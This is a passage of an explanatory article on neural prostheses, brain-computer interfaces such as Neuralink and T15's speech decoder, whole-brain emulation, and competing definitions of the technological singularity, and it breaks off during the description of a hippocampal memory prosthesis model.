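# Neural prosthetics, whole-brain digitisation and the singularity

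## What do neural prostheses and digitised brains have to do with a singularity?

A neural prosthesis is a device that restores or replaces a function of the nervous system by exchanging signals with it. The most familiar example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses for the hearing nerve. Brain digitisation means scanning a whole brain and running it as software, or replacing the brain with electronics. Nobody has done either with a human brain. A technological singularity is a period of technological change so fast that earlier experience no longer predicts what follows. Most writers on the subject expect machines more intelligent than people to cause it.

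Neural prostheses, digitised brains and the singularity are often discussed together, largely because the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil predicted that, as part of a singularity, people would link their brains to computers and copy them into software in the 2030s. But an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is weak evidence that anyone can copy a brain, and copying one would not by itself bring about a singularity.

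### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise that voltage (excitation) or lower it (inhibition). If it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a long fibre called the axon. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so the information lies mainly in their number and timing.

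A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the pulse triggers the release of a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, rather than crossing to the next cell itself. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and changes that cell's voltage. Some synapses change the voltage much more than others, and a single neuron can have thousands of synapses.

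Synapses also undergo lasting changes in strength or number, called plasticity, and learning and memory depend on these changes. In one well-studied form, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one. A person's memories therefore seem to lie largely in the pattern of synapses, so people who hope to copy a brain want to map its synapses.

Such a map, called a connectome, records all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron through the stack. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons) and the adult fruit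 fly (roughly 140,000). The largest human sample imaged at that resolution is about a cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the brain.

A connectome mapped with electron microscopy reveals little about which neurotransmitter a synapse uses, which receptors it has, or how a cell's ion channels (the pores that set how readily it fires) are distributed. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, count ion concentrations, receptor densities and chemical tags on proteins as part of the network's state, and two brains with identical wiring could differ in all of these. The online essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* compares a scan of a particular brain, synaptic strengths included, to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. Present connectomes provide less than that, because neuroscientists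 still have to infer much of how each neuron and synapse behaves, whereas an engineer can run an artificial network from its weights and architecture.

### Three routes from brain to machine

Writers on the singularity tend to conflate three different projects: linking a brain to a computer, replacing neurons with electronics inside the skull, and scanning a brain to run it as a program.

Linking a brain to a computer leaves the brain in place and still doing its own thinking. The usual device is a brain-computer interface (BCI), which records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine; some also send signals back. An interface can work without anyone understanding much about the brain. In the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) guessed that the electrodes might not need precisely chosen targets, because the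 user's brain would learn to work with whatever neurons they reached. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. Vinge saw adding a fast channel to the brain's existing senses as far harder, and did not expect that pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain would achieve it. This difference between restoring a lost function and adding a new one matters a great deal for any forecast that starts from medical implants.

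Replacing neurons in place requires more capable electronics. Each substitute must respond to its neighbours as the lost neuron did, and keep changing with experience as that neuron would have. The replacement might stop at one damaged region. In full gradual replacement, neurons in a living brain are swapped for electronic equivalents a few at a time until nothing biological remains. There is only one brain at every stage, with no separate copy.

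*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way. Present methods would destroy the original, because mapping synapses requires slicing the tissue. The resulting copy would be a file that its owner could duplicate, pause, or run faster on faster hardware. Most arguments that digitised brains would transform the world depend on those properties. An implant would not give a brain any of them, and a brain rebuilt in electronics might have them only if its designers had provided a way to read out its state.

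Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that to emulate a brain, engineers need a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. They do not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole brain produces thought. This hypothesis makes emulation attractive to people who despair of understanding intelligence. However, Sandberg and Bostrom add that some functional understanding is necessary to recognise which data are relevant and to test whether the result works.

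The distinction between the routes is least clear in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where one list of principles includes yearly doublings in the resolution of brain scans, computerised neural implants, billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries, and machines that redesign themselves. Kurzweil treats existing implants as the start of machine intelligence in the brain and expects that intelligence to double in power at least every year until it exceeds the biological part. This argument is missing a step, because a device that passes signals to and from neurons does not take over any thinking, so faster chips inside it need not make its user any cleverer.

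### Simulation and emulation

Whether a program counts as a copied brain depends on what it copies. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whatever goes on inside the model. An emulation arrives at the same outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal workings. Sandberg and Bostrom took the second word from computing, where one program can mimic the low-level functions of another machine, and gave the distinction a formal shape. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I the input it receives. The brain then follows two rules:

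x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f turns one state into the next, and g turns the state into an output O, such as speech or movement. A model has its own state and update rule, F. It simulates the brain if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

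No model could track a real brain exactly for long, because brains are very plausibly chaotic and tiny initial differences would grow until the copy diverged from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a less strict test, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then do things the original might well have done, though not necessarily the same things the original did.

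Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

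Even professionals use the term "brain simulation" somewhat inconsistently. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) calls large language models widely successful brain simulations, since they match human behaviour without the brain's architecture. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says they are not brain simulators at all, because they process information differently from a brain. On the input-output definition, the first usage is the defensible one, though such a model simulates only a person's writing and speech, a small part of what a brain does.

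What would a program need before anyone could call it an emulation? In the summary that accompanies their report, Zanichelli and colleagues set five requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- It covers approximately all the neurons of the brain.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It models the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which treat the cell as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires a spike at a threshold, ignoring its branching shape.
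- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

In the summary, a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume; the full report's threshold is 90% of the neurons. A program that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and how closely its predictions match a living brain is measured separately.

The list of five does not include plasticity, so a program could satisfy it with every synapse fixed. Such a program could not form a lasting memory by changing its connections. Schons, who co-wrote the report, sets a stricter standard in the *Guide*: full growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. The stricter standard is more relevant to a singularity, because an emulated scientist who could not learn would be of limited use in research.

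Sandberg and Bostrom also grade success by how closely the program resembles a particular person. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without reproducing any one person. An individual emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. They list two further levels, an emulation that is conscious and one that is rightly described as the same person continuing, but decline to assess either. People who want a backup of themselves need an emulation that preserves their memories and character. An employer would need only a program able to do the job, so emulation could have its economic consequences without giving anyone immortality.

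### Three meanings of "singularity"

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the oldest of the three, does not use the word "singularity". It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good, a British statistician, called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and estimated the cost of simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars per neuron. But his claim concerns only the feedback loop, which would work just as well in a machine that did not resemble a brain.

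Vinge's singularity is a limit to prediction, a point at which "our models must be discarded". The word had a history by then. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary accelerating progress in mind. For Vinge the essence was intelligence greater than human, and people could no more foresee its doings than animals can foresee ours. Vinge listed four ways it might come about:

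- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Neural prostheses fall under interfaces on Vinge's list. Vinge described artificial limbs, and the connectors between nerve and silicon that they require, as a near-term step towards direct communication between brain and machine. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building an artificial one from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Scanning a brain and running it is not listed separately, though it could be counted under computers. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

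Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. It culminates in the merger of biological thinking with technology, after which no distinction between human and machine remains. He explains the mathematical origin of the term with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. His forecast, however, rests on exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil concedes this and argues that the change would look like a rupture only to unenhanced people, because enhanced people would keep up. He is also more confident than Vinge that meaningful statements about life after the singularity are possible now.

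Later writers treated these meanings as one. The philosopher David Chalmers notes at the start of *The Singularity* that the intelligence explosion now often goes by that name. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, present "the Singularity" of Vinge and Kurzweil as a later label for Good's explosion. That is a fair shorthand for Vinge, who quotes Good at length, but it omits Kurzweil's distinctive idea that people will merge with computers. If machines began designing ever better machines while nobody had an implant, Good's explosion would be under way and Vinge's limit to prediction would probably follow, but Kurzweil's merger would not have happened. The merger could also happen without an explosion, if people joined themselves to computers by small steps over two centuries, with ample time to adjust at each one.

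### Two claims, not one

Two claims connect brain digitisation to a singularity, and people who assert one often think they have shown the other. The first is that digitised brains would produce a singularity. The Oxford report *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* illustrates the appeal of this claim. It predicts dramatic consequences from emulation because emulation would allow software intelligence and "copyable human capital", that is, skilled workers whom an owner could duplicate. The second claim is that a singularity needs digitised brains, either because no machine will match human intelligence until somebody has copied the human brain, or because a singularity without human minds inside it would not count as one.

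Digitised brains could be sufficient for an intelligence explosion without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. In the first case, a million copies of a gifted engineer would set off an explosion, but artificial intelligence of a quite different design could do so too, and sooner. In the second, copying the brain is the only way to build a machine that thinks as well as a person, but the copies are too slow and expensive to speed anything up.

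The same distinction applies to forecasts. A forecast of early brain digitisation implies an earlier singularity only if the first claim is true. A forecast of late digitisation, or a proof that it will never happen, implies a later singularity only if the second is true.

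## What can brain implants read today?

Linking a brain to a computer is the most advanced of the three routes. As of late 2026, people with paralysis use implants to move cursors, type and talk through a computer, at up to 56 words per minute. The implants record from a small sample of neurons, mostly in brain areas that control movement, and software works out which movement the user is attempting.

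### From spikes to words

When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around it, and a nearby electrode can detect this. The farther away the electrode is, the harder it is to tell one neuron's signal from another's. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, the engineer Douglas Weber compares the task to recording two people chatting in a packed stadium, where their voices blur into the others as the microphone moves away. Electrodes on the scalp pick up little more than the roar of the crowd. A grid laid on the brain's surface records the combined activity of thousands of neurons. To record spikes from individual cells, surgeons have to push electrodes a millimetre or more into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The standard tool for this is the Utah array, a tiny grid of silicon needles. According to the clinical review *Brain-computer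 interface*, a patient first received a 96-electrode version in 2004.

The most fully documented modern system belongs to a man known as T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed apart from his eyes and slight movements of his neck, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four Utah arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe what happens when he tries to talk:

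1. The hardware samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, and a filter keeps only the frequencies at which spikes show up.
2. Software extracts two features from each electrode. One is a count of the moments when the voltage dips below a threshold, set at 4.5 times its typical size, which usually means that a neuron nearby has fired. The other is the total power of the filtered signal. The result is 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
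3. A neural network turns the latest stretch of those numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence. It does this every 80 milliseconds.
4. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the likeliest sequence that fits the sounds. When he finishes a sentence, a larger language model re-ranks the candidates.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can read them out in an imitation of his voice before the illness.

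The network in step 3 is the decoder. It learned from examples of T15 trying to say sentences that the researchers had put on a screen, so they already knew the right answers. His signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining itself in the background on what he says. His cursor works in much the same way. He imagines moving his hand, and a second decoder turns the activity into a direction and speed, while a third detects clicks.

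Nobody needs to know what a particular neuron's activity means, as long as it varies reliably with the intended sound or movement. In T15's case, the software does much of the adapting, whereas Vinge expected the user's brain to adapt to the interface.

A decoder can still fail when the situation differs from its training. For *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (2026), Brosler, Liu and colleagues recorded from surface grids in three people with paralysis and asked two of them to attempt a phrase and a gesture at the same time. Networks trained only on separate phrases and gestures decoded the combinations less well than networks trained on the combinations. Training on both kinds of example largely solved the problem, though the vocabularies were tiny, with five phrases and four gestures for one participant and ten of each for the other. The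 brain activity that accompanies a word evidently depends on what else the person is trying to do.

### Speech and typing

T15 has used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, mostly with no researcher present. He has produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 per minute, and he holds a full-time job. Without the system, he communicated at 6.8 words per minute through an expert interpreter or 6.3 with a mouse controlled by head movements.

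The often-quoted accuracy of over 99% of words comes from tests in which he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tires him less, he reached about 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as completely right and corrected another 13% himself. About 26% were mostly right and the remaining 8% or so were wrong. Part of the gap between tests and conversation arises because one wrong word keeps a sentence from counting as completely right, and long utterances have more chances for an error.

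Decoding failures tend to produce fluent sentences that T15 did not mean, because the language model steers the output towards plausible English. One sentence that he rated "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener may not notice such errors. In everyday conversation they are a nuisance that T15 can fix on screen, but they are a more serious warning for anyone who hopes to read minds, because some of the fluency comes from the software.

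Cables run through T15's skin to a rack of computers on a cart, and his carers need about 20 minutes each day to set everything up. The results come from him alone, and Card and colleagues do not know how well they would carry over to other people.

A second recent system decodes typing. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, attempted the finger movements used to type on an ordinary keyboard. The decoder needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes this accuracy as on a par with able-bodied typing. A language model cleaned up the output here too.

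### Neuralink

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known maker of brain implants. Its coin-sized N1 implant sits in a hole in the skull and connects to 64 flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex. The implant sends compressed data by Bluetooth and charges wirelessly, so no cable passes through the skin. Other groups had already tried most of these features, including thin flexible threads. Neuralink's contribution was to combine them in a single wireless device that a person can use at home.

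The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed below the neck since a swimming accident in 2016. He received the implant in January 2024. In his first research session he controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. This was a record for a brain-computer interface, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). Within weeks, threads began to pull out of the brain. Arbaugh told Scientific American that 85% of them had moved out of position, and for a time he feared losing the use of the device. Neuralink's engineers then rewrote the software to make better use of the remaining signals, and he later reached 8.0 bits per second.

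Arbaugh did better with most of his threads displaced than he had at the start, so the number of electrodes is a poor guide to what a user can do, at least for a task as simple as steering a cursor. The retraction was still a failure, and Neuralink planned to insert the threads eight millimetres deep in the next participant, instead of three to five. Electrodes do not always lose contact in this way. In T15's brain, over 90% of the electrodes on each array could detect spikes throughout the 19 months.

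Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026 and more than 30 by November. It is also running a trial of speech decoding. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays the company's report that several participants had passed 10 bits per second, and that participants had typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. If the typing figure is accurate, it is nearly twice the rate in the published typing study. But the review *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* notes that most of what is known about Neuralink's results comes from trial registrations and company posts, and that there is no systematic peer-reviewed account of the implant's performance or safety. The results from T15 therefore deserve more weight, even though they concern one man.

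In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial called LINK. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial whose results a manufacturer can use to apply for approval. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has allowed Neuralink to test the implant, not to sell it, and that a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval. Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will finish.

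### Implants in China and in blood vessels

NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, is the first implanted brain-computer interface approved for commercial sale. China's medical regulator approved it on 13 March 2026. The trial that preceded approval involved 32 cases, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). NEO is far simpler than Neuralink's implant. Its eight contacts rest on the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so nothing enters the brain. When the user tries to grasp something, a computer detects the attempt and closes a robotic glove around the user's hand. According to BrainFacts' *ICYMI* (2026), recipients must be between 18 and 60 and partially paralysed from a neck injury, with some movement left in their upper arms.

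Surgeons had implanted NEO commercially 14 times by 5 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. The 120 are people in China who have had a brain-computer interface of any make for over a month. The president of Huashan Hospital in Shanghai, which helped lead the NEO trial, reported that a year after surgery 81% of participants had significantly better arm and hand function without any external device. Repeated practice may have helped their own nerves to recover, which would be a separate benefit from reading signals. The published evidence is thin, though, and *Brain-computer interfaces in China* (Kovalev, 2026) lists only one preprint, covering one patient.

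Approval doesn't show how much a device can read. The first implant to reach the market detects little more than an attempt to open or close a hand, and having electrodes that stay outside the brain probably helped it win approval.

More ambitious Chinese devices are still in trials. NeuroXess lays a flexible grid with 256 channels on the surface of the cortex. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that the regulator's evaluation centre accepted the device for faster review in July 2026, which is not yet an approval. StairMed inserts flexible threads into the cortex, as Neuralink does. In *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), the company said that three people with quadriplegia could control cursors smoothly.

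Synchron, an American company, makes an implant that doesn't require opening the skull. Surgeons thread the Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. In an Australian study, four patients with severe paralysis used it at home for digital tasks, and *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* reports no serious harm from the device in up to 12 months of follow-up. The operation is easier, but the signal is coarser because the vein's wall separates the electrodes from the brain.

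For some tasks, a camera that follows the eyes can be faster than an implant. The first two people to receive a Stentrode in Synchron's American trial could already communicate with an eye tracker, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*. Card and colleagues compared the two methods in T15, who has a penetrating implant. On a grid of small squares, he managed 2.9 bits per second with the neural cursor and 0.8 with his gaze. With large squares, he managed 1.7 with the cursor and 2.6 with his gaze. An eye tracker, which requires no surgery, may therefore be the better choice for someone who only needs to press big buttons.

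### How fast is the link?

Bits per second can be used to compare these interfaces with hand movements and speech. Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. T15 used a 14-by-14 grid of 196 small squares, so each correct choice conveyed log₂ 196, or about 7.6 bits. His 2.9 bits per second therefore amounts to roughly one correct square every 2.6 seconds.

The same method gives an upper limit for his speech. If all 125,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 125,000, or about 16.9 bits. At 56 words per minute:

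(56 ÷ 60) × 16.9 ≈ 15.8 bits per second

The true figure is a good deal lower, because some words come out wrong and because English is predictable. After "thank you very", almost anyone can guess the next word. A common rough estimate, going back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, is one bit per letter. At five letters per word, T15's speech carries under 5 bits per second.

The table applies both calculations to ordinary speech and typing. The conversation figure, 140 words per minute, is Neuralink's target as reported by Tesla North. The phone typing figure is an average for able-bodied people in the same age group as the typing study's faster participant. It comes from the website Live in the Future and is less reliable.

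| Channel | Words per minute | Upper limit (bits per second) | At one bit per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by implant, published study | 22 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 27 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Speech by implant, T15 at home | 56 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary conversation | 140 | 39.5 | 11.7 |

The best decoded speech thus runs at about 40% of the speed of conversation, before accounting for errors, and implant typing runs at about 80% of the speed of thumb typing on a phone. Cursor control has come closest to normal speed. Neuralink puts ordinary mouse control at about 10 bits per second, which Arbaugh approached and some later participants have reportedly passed.

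However, cursor rates and speech rates are not directly comparable. The target squares in a grid test are random, so the selections contain no redundancy, whereas much of each word is predictable. If Arbaugh used his 8 bits per second to pick letters from a keyboard of 27 keys, each key would be worth about 4.8 bits. He could type about 1.7 letters per second, or 20 words per minute, which is slow for speech.

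These rates give little support to the idea that implants already extend human intelligence. Arbaugh's implant lets him control a cursor. If he puts a question to a chatbot, he enters it through the computer and reads the answer with his eyes, as everybody else does. The artificial intelligence in such a system mostly works out what the user is trying to do. Vance, in *The Merge*, nevertheless introduces Arbaugh as the closest thing there is to a cyborg, with artificial intelligence "fused right into his brain". T15 benefits greatly from his implant, which is about eight times as fast as his interpreter. But a healthy person who can speak and use a mouse already has a link to the computer that is at least as fast, and people don't usually consider a mouse an extension of the mind.

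Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus implant, on a benchmark that Paradromics designed itself. This figure measures how much information the device can transmit, not how fast a paralysed person has communicated with it. It is around five times the table's upper limit for ordinary conversation, so a person using such an implant to talk would soon be limited by the time it takes to think of a sentence and attempt to say it. The spare capacity would still be useful for reducing errors or controlling a robotic arm with many joints. It would not speed up the user's thinking, because the decoder works on commands to the muscles, which the brain issues after most of the thinking is done.

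Implants also record very few neurons. If each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes picked up a different neuron, the implant would record about one in 84 million of the brain's neurons. So few are enough to decode intended movements because information about movement is spread widely through the motor cortex. T15's electrodes are in a speech area, but they also pick up enough about his imagined hand movements to steer a cursor. A decoder can therefore identify intended words almost perfectly even though the implant misses nearly everything else in the brain, including the synapses that hold the person's memories.

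None of these reading devices takes over the work of a neuron. When the threads of Arbaugh's implant retracted, he lost much of his control over the cursor, but his brain kept working as it had before the operation.

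## Has electronics ever replaced part of a brain?

Electronic devices have replaced the function of dead sensory cells in more than a million people, nearly all of them users of cochlear implants. In animal experiments, electronics has also replaced the function of a few small circuits deeper in the nervous system. Nobody has replaced a region of a human brain. The best-known attempt, a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, assists a living hippocampus and cannot work without one.

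### The cochlear implant

The cochlea is a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear, where about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into signals for the hearing nerve. Cells near the entrance respond to high notes and cells near the tip to low ones. When hair cells die, many of the nerve fibres connected to them survive, and a cochlear implant stimulates those fibres directly.

In a cochlear implant, a microphone picks up sound, and a processor behind the ear splits it into frequency bands and continually measures the loudness of each. A coil sends these measurements through the skin to a row of 12 to 22 electrodes inside the cochlea. Each electrode delivers pulses whose strength follows the loudness of one band, and its position along the cochlea largely determines the pitch the user hears.

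Many adults who went deaf after learning to talk can follow speech in a quiet room with a cochlear implant, and some can use the telephone. They do much worse in noise, and music often sounds poor. Current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so neighbouring electrodes stimulate overlapping groups of nerve fibres, and most users have only about eight independent channels. Speech needs very few channels. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues reported in Science that people with normal hearing could understand simple sentences reduced to four bands of noise. The user's brain has to learn to interpret the new signal, which can take months. Children born deaf do best if they receive the implant in their first years, when the auditory cortex adapts most easily.

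If disease has destroyed the hearing nerve as well, surgeons can place electrodes on the brainstem, where the nerve used to end. Most recipients then hear sounds and find lip-reading easier, but few understand speech by ear alone.

### A chip under the retina

Age-related macular degeneration kills the light-sensitive cells (photoreceptors) in the centre of the retina, which people use to read and recognise faces. In a late form called geographic atrophy, these cells are gone, but many of the nerve cells that received their signals remain. PRIMA, a chip two millimetres square from the American company Science Corporation, replaces the photoreceptors. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip as near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into a current, like a tiny solar panel, and the current stimulates the bipolar cells, the next cells in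 the chain. Earlier retinal implants mostly targeted the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Retinal Physician's *Implant Restores Central Vision in GA* lists stimulating the bipolar cells among PRIMA's advantages, because it uses more of the retina's own processing.

The main evidence comes from a trial published in 2025. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, by Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, describes 38 people who received the chip. A year later the researchers could assess 32 of them, because three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Twenty-six of the 32 (81%) had improved by at least 0.2 on the logMAR scale, a logarithmic measure of the smallest letters a person can read. According to Science Corp., the average gain was 25.5 letters on a standard eye chart. Each letter counts for 0.02 logMAR, so this is a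 gain of 0.51 logMAR. The smallest readable letters therefore shrank by a factor of 10^0.51, or about 3.2.

This is a large effect, but it is not normal sight. Retinal Physician's *PRIMA Implant Shows Clinical Potential* puts the average final acuity at around 20/400, so a user must stand 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight could read at 400. That is about the limit set by the pixels, which are a tenth of a millimetre wide. Some participants read much smaller print with the zoom and contrast controls, so magnification accounts for part of the improvement. The trial had no control group, and Science Corporation helped fund it.

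Most participants (84%) reported using the device to read letters, numbers or words at home. They first had to learn to read with it, and Science Corp.'s *Information for Healthcare Professionals* describes 60 hours of training with a specialist. Patients told the Foundation Fighting Blindness that the restored field of view was quite narrow.

Nineteen of the 38 participants had serious adverse events, 26 in all. Ophthalmology Times lists raised pressure in the eye (six events), tears at the edge of the retina (five), bleeding under the retina during surgery (three) and holes in the macula, the centre of the retina (three). The investigators blamed none of the events on the chip alone. Twenty-one occurred within two months of surgery, and 20 of those cleared up within a further two months. On average, participants kept their existing peripheral vision.

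PRIMA received a CE mark in July 2026, so Science Corporation can sell it in 30 European countries. It is not yet on sale in the United States. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company is seeking US approval through the Humanitarian Device Exemption, a route for devices that treat small groups of patients. The exemption requires evidence of safety and probable benefit, but not the usual proof of effectiveness.

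### When the manufacturer withdraws

The Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight, had 60 electrodes on the inner surface of the retina. It gave people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the photoreceptors, a rough sense of light, movement and edges. Modern Retina's *Retinal prosthesis system ranks high in safety, performance* called it a safe option, based on five years of follow-up in 30 patients. People with retinal implants depend on the manufacturer for the glasses, processor and spare parts.

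Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. By then more than 350 people had one. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or replacements. If the external equipment broke, the user went blind again, and the useless implant left in the eye could complicate a medical scan. A trial of surgical safety does not measure this risk. PRIMA was nearly abandoned too when its original developer, the French company Pixium Vision, became insolvent, but Science Corporation bought the technology in 2024.

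The dependence would be far more serious for someone whose memory or reasoning ran on a company's hardware. A person who loses an Argus II returns to the blindness they had before the operation, but someone who had replaced living brain tissue could not return to their earlier condition, because the tissue would be gone.

### Implants in the visual cortex

A retinal implant cannot help a person whose optic nerve is dead. Cortical implants bypass the eye and the nerve by stimulating the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. A brief train of pulses at one electrode makes the user see a phosphene, a spot of light. Designers hope to form useful shapes from many phosphenes, though these do not combine as neatly as the pixels of a screen.

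The most advanced academic project is the intracortical visual prosthesis (ICVP) from the Illinois Institute of Technology, a set of small wireless stimulators in the visual cortex. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that surgeons at Rush University Medical Center have implanted it in a third patient. The developers compare the vision it provides to looking through the holes of a colander. It is meant to provide just enough vision for simple tasks that people guide by sight. Users still need a cane or guide dog, and the device does not let them read or recognise faces.

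Neuralink's version is called Blindsight. In September 2024 the FDA gave it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not mean the agency has found the device safe or effective. In June 2025 Musk predicted a first human implant within six to twelve months. *Neuralink Blindsight* (AI Shift News) found that the company had still published no report of one by October 2026. *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Musk then said the device was ready and waiting for regulators. On 3 December he called the first operation imminent, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026). There are therefore no human results to judge. Neuralink also hopes to help people blind from birth, whose visual cortex has never learned to interpret signals from the eyes.

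Cortical implants give cruder vision than PRIMA because the electronics has more to replace. PRIMA sends its signal to a retina that still has most of its layers. A cortical implant bypasses the processing in the retina and the thalamus (the relay between eye and cortex), and nobody knows how to reproduce the spike patterns they would have sent.

### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, turns recent experience into long-term memories. People who lose it on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of events. Signals pass through it from the dentate gyrus to a region called CA3, then to CA1, and then onward. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California, with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest, set out to build a device that would bridge CA3 and CA1. It would record spikes in CA3, calculate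 the spikes a healthy CA1 would produce in response, and stimulate CA1 in that pattern.

#### The model

Song, Harway and colleagues (2014), in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, give the calculation. They call it a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, because it uses the spikes of many CA3 neurons to predict those of many CA1 neurons. Each CA1 neuron has its own set of equations. Time runs in steps of two milliseconds, and xₙ(t) is 1 if CA3 neuron n fires at time t and 0 if it does not. In slightly simplified notation:

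w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε

y(t) = 1 if w(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

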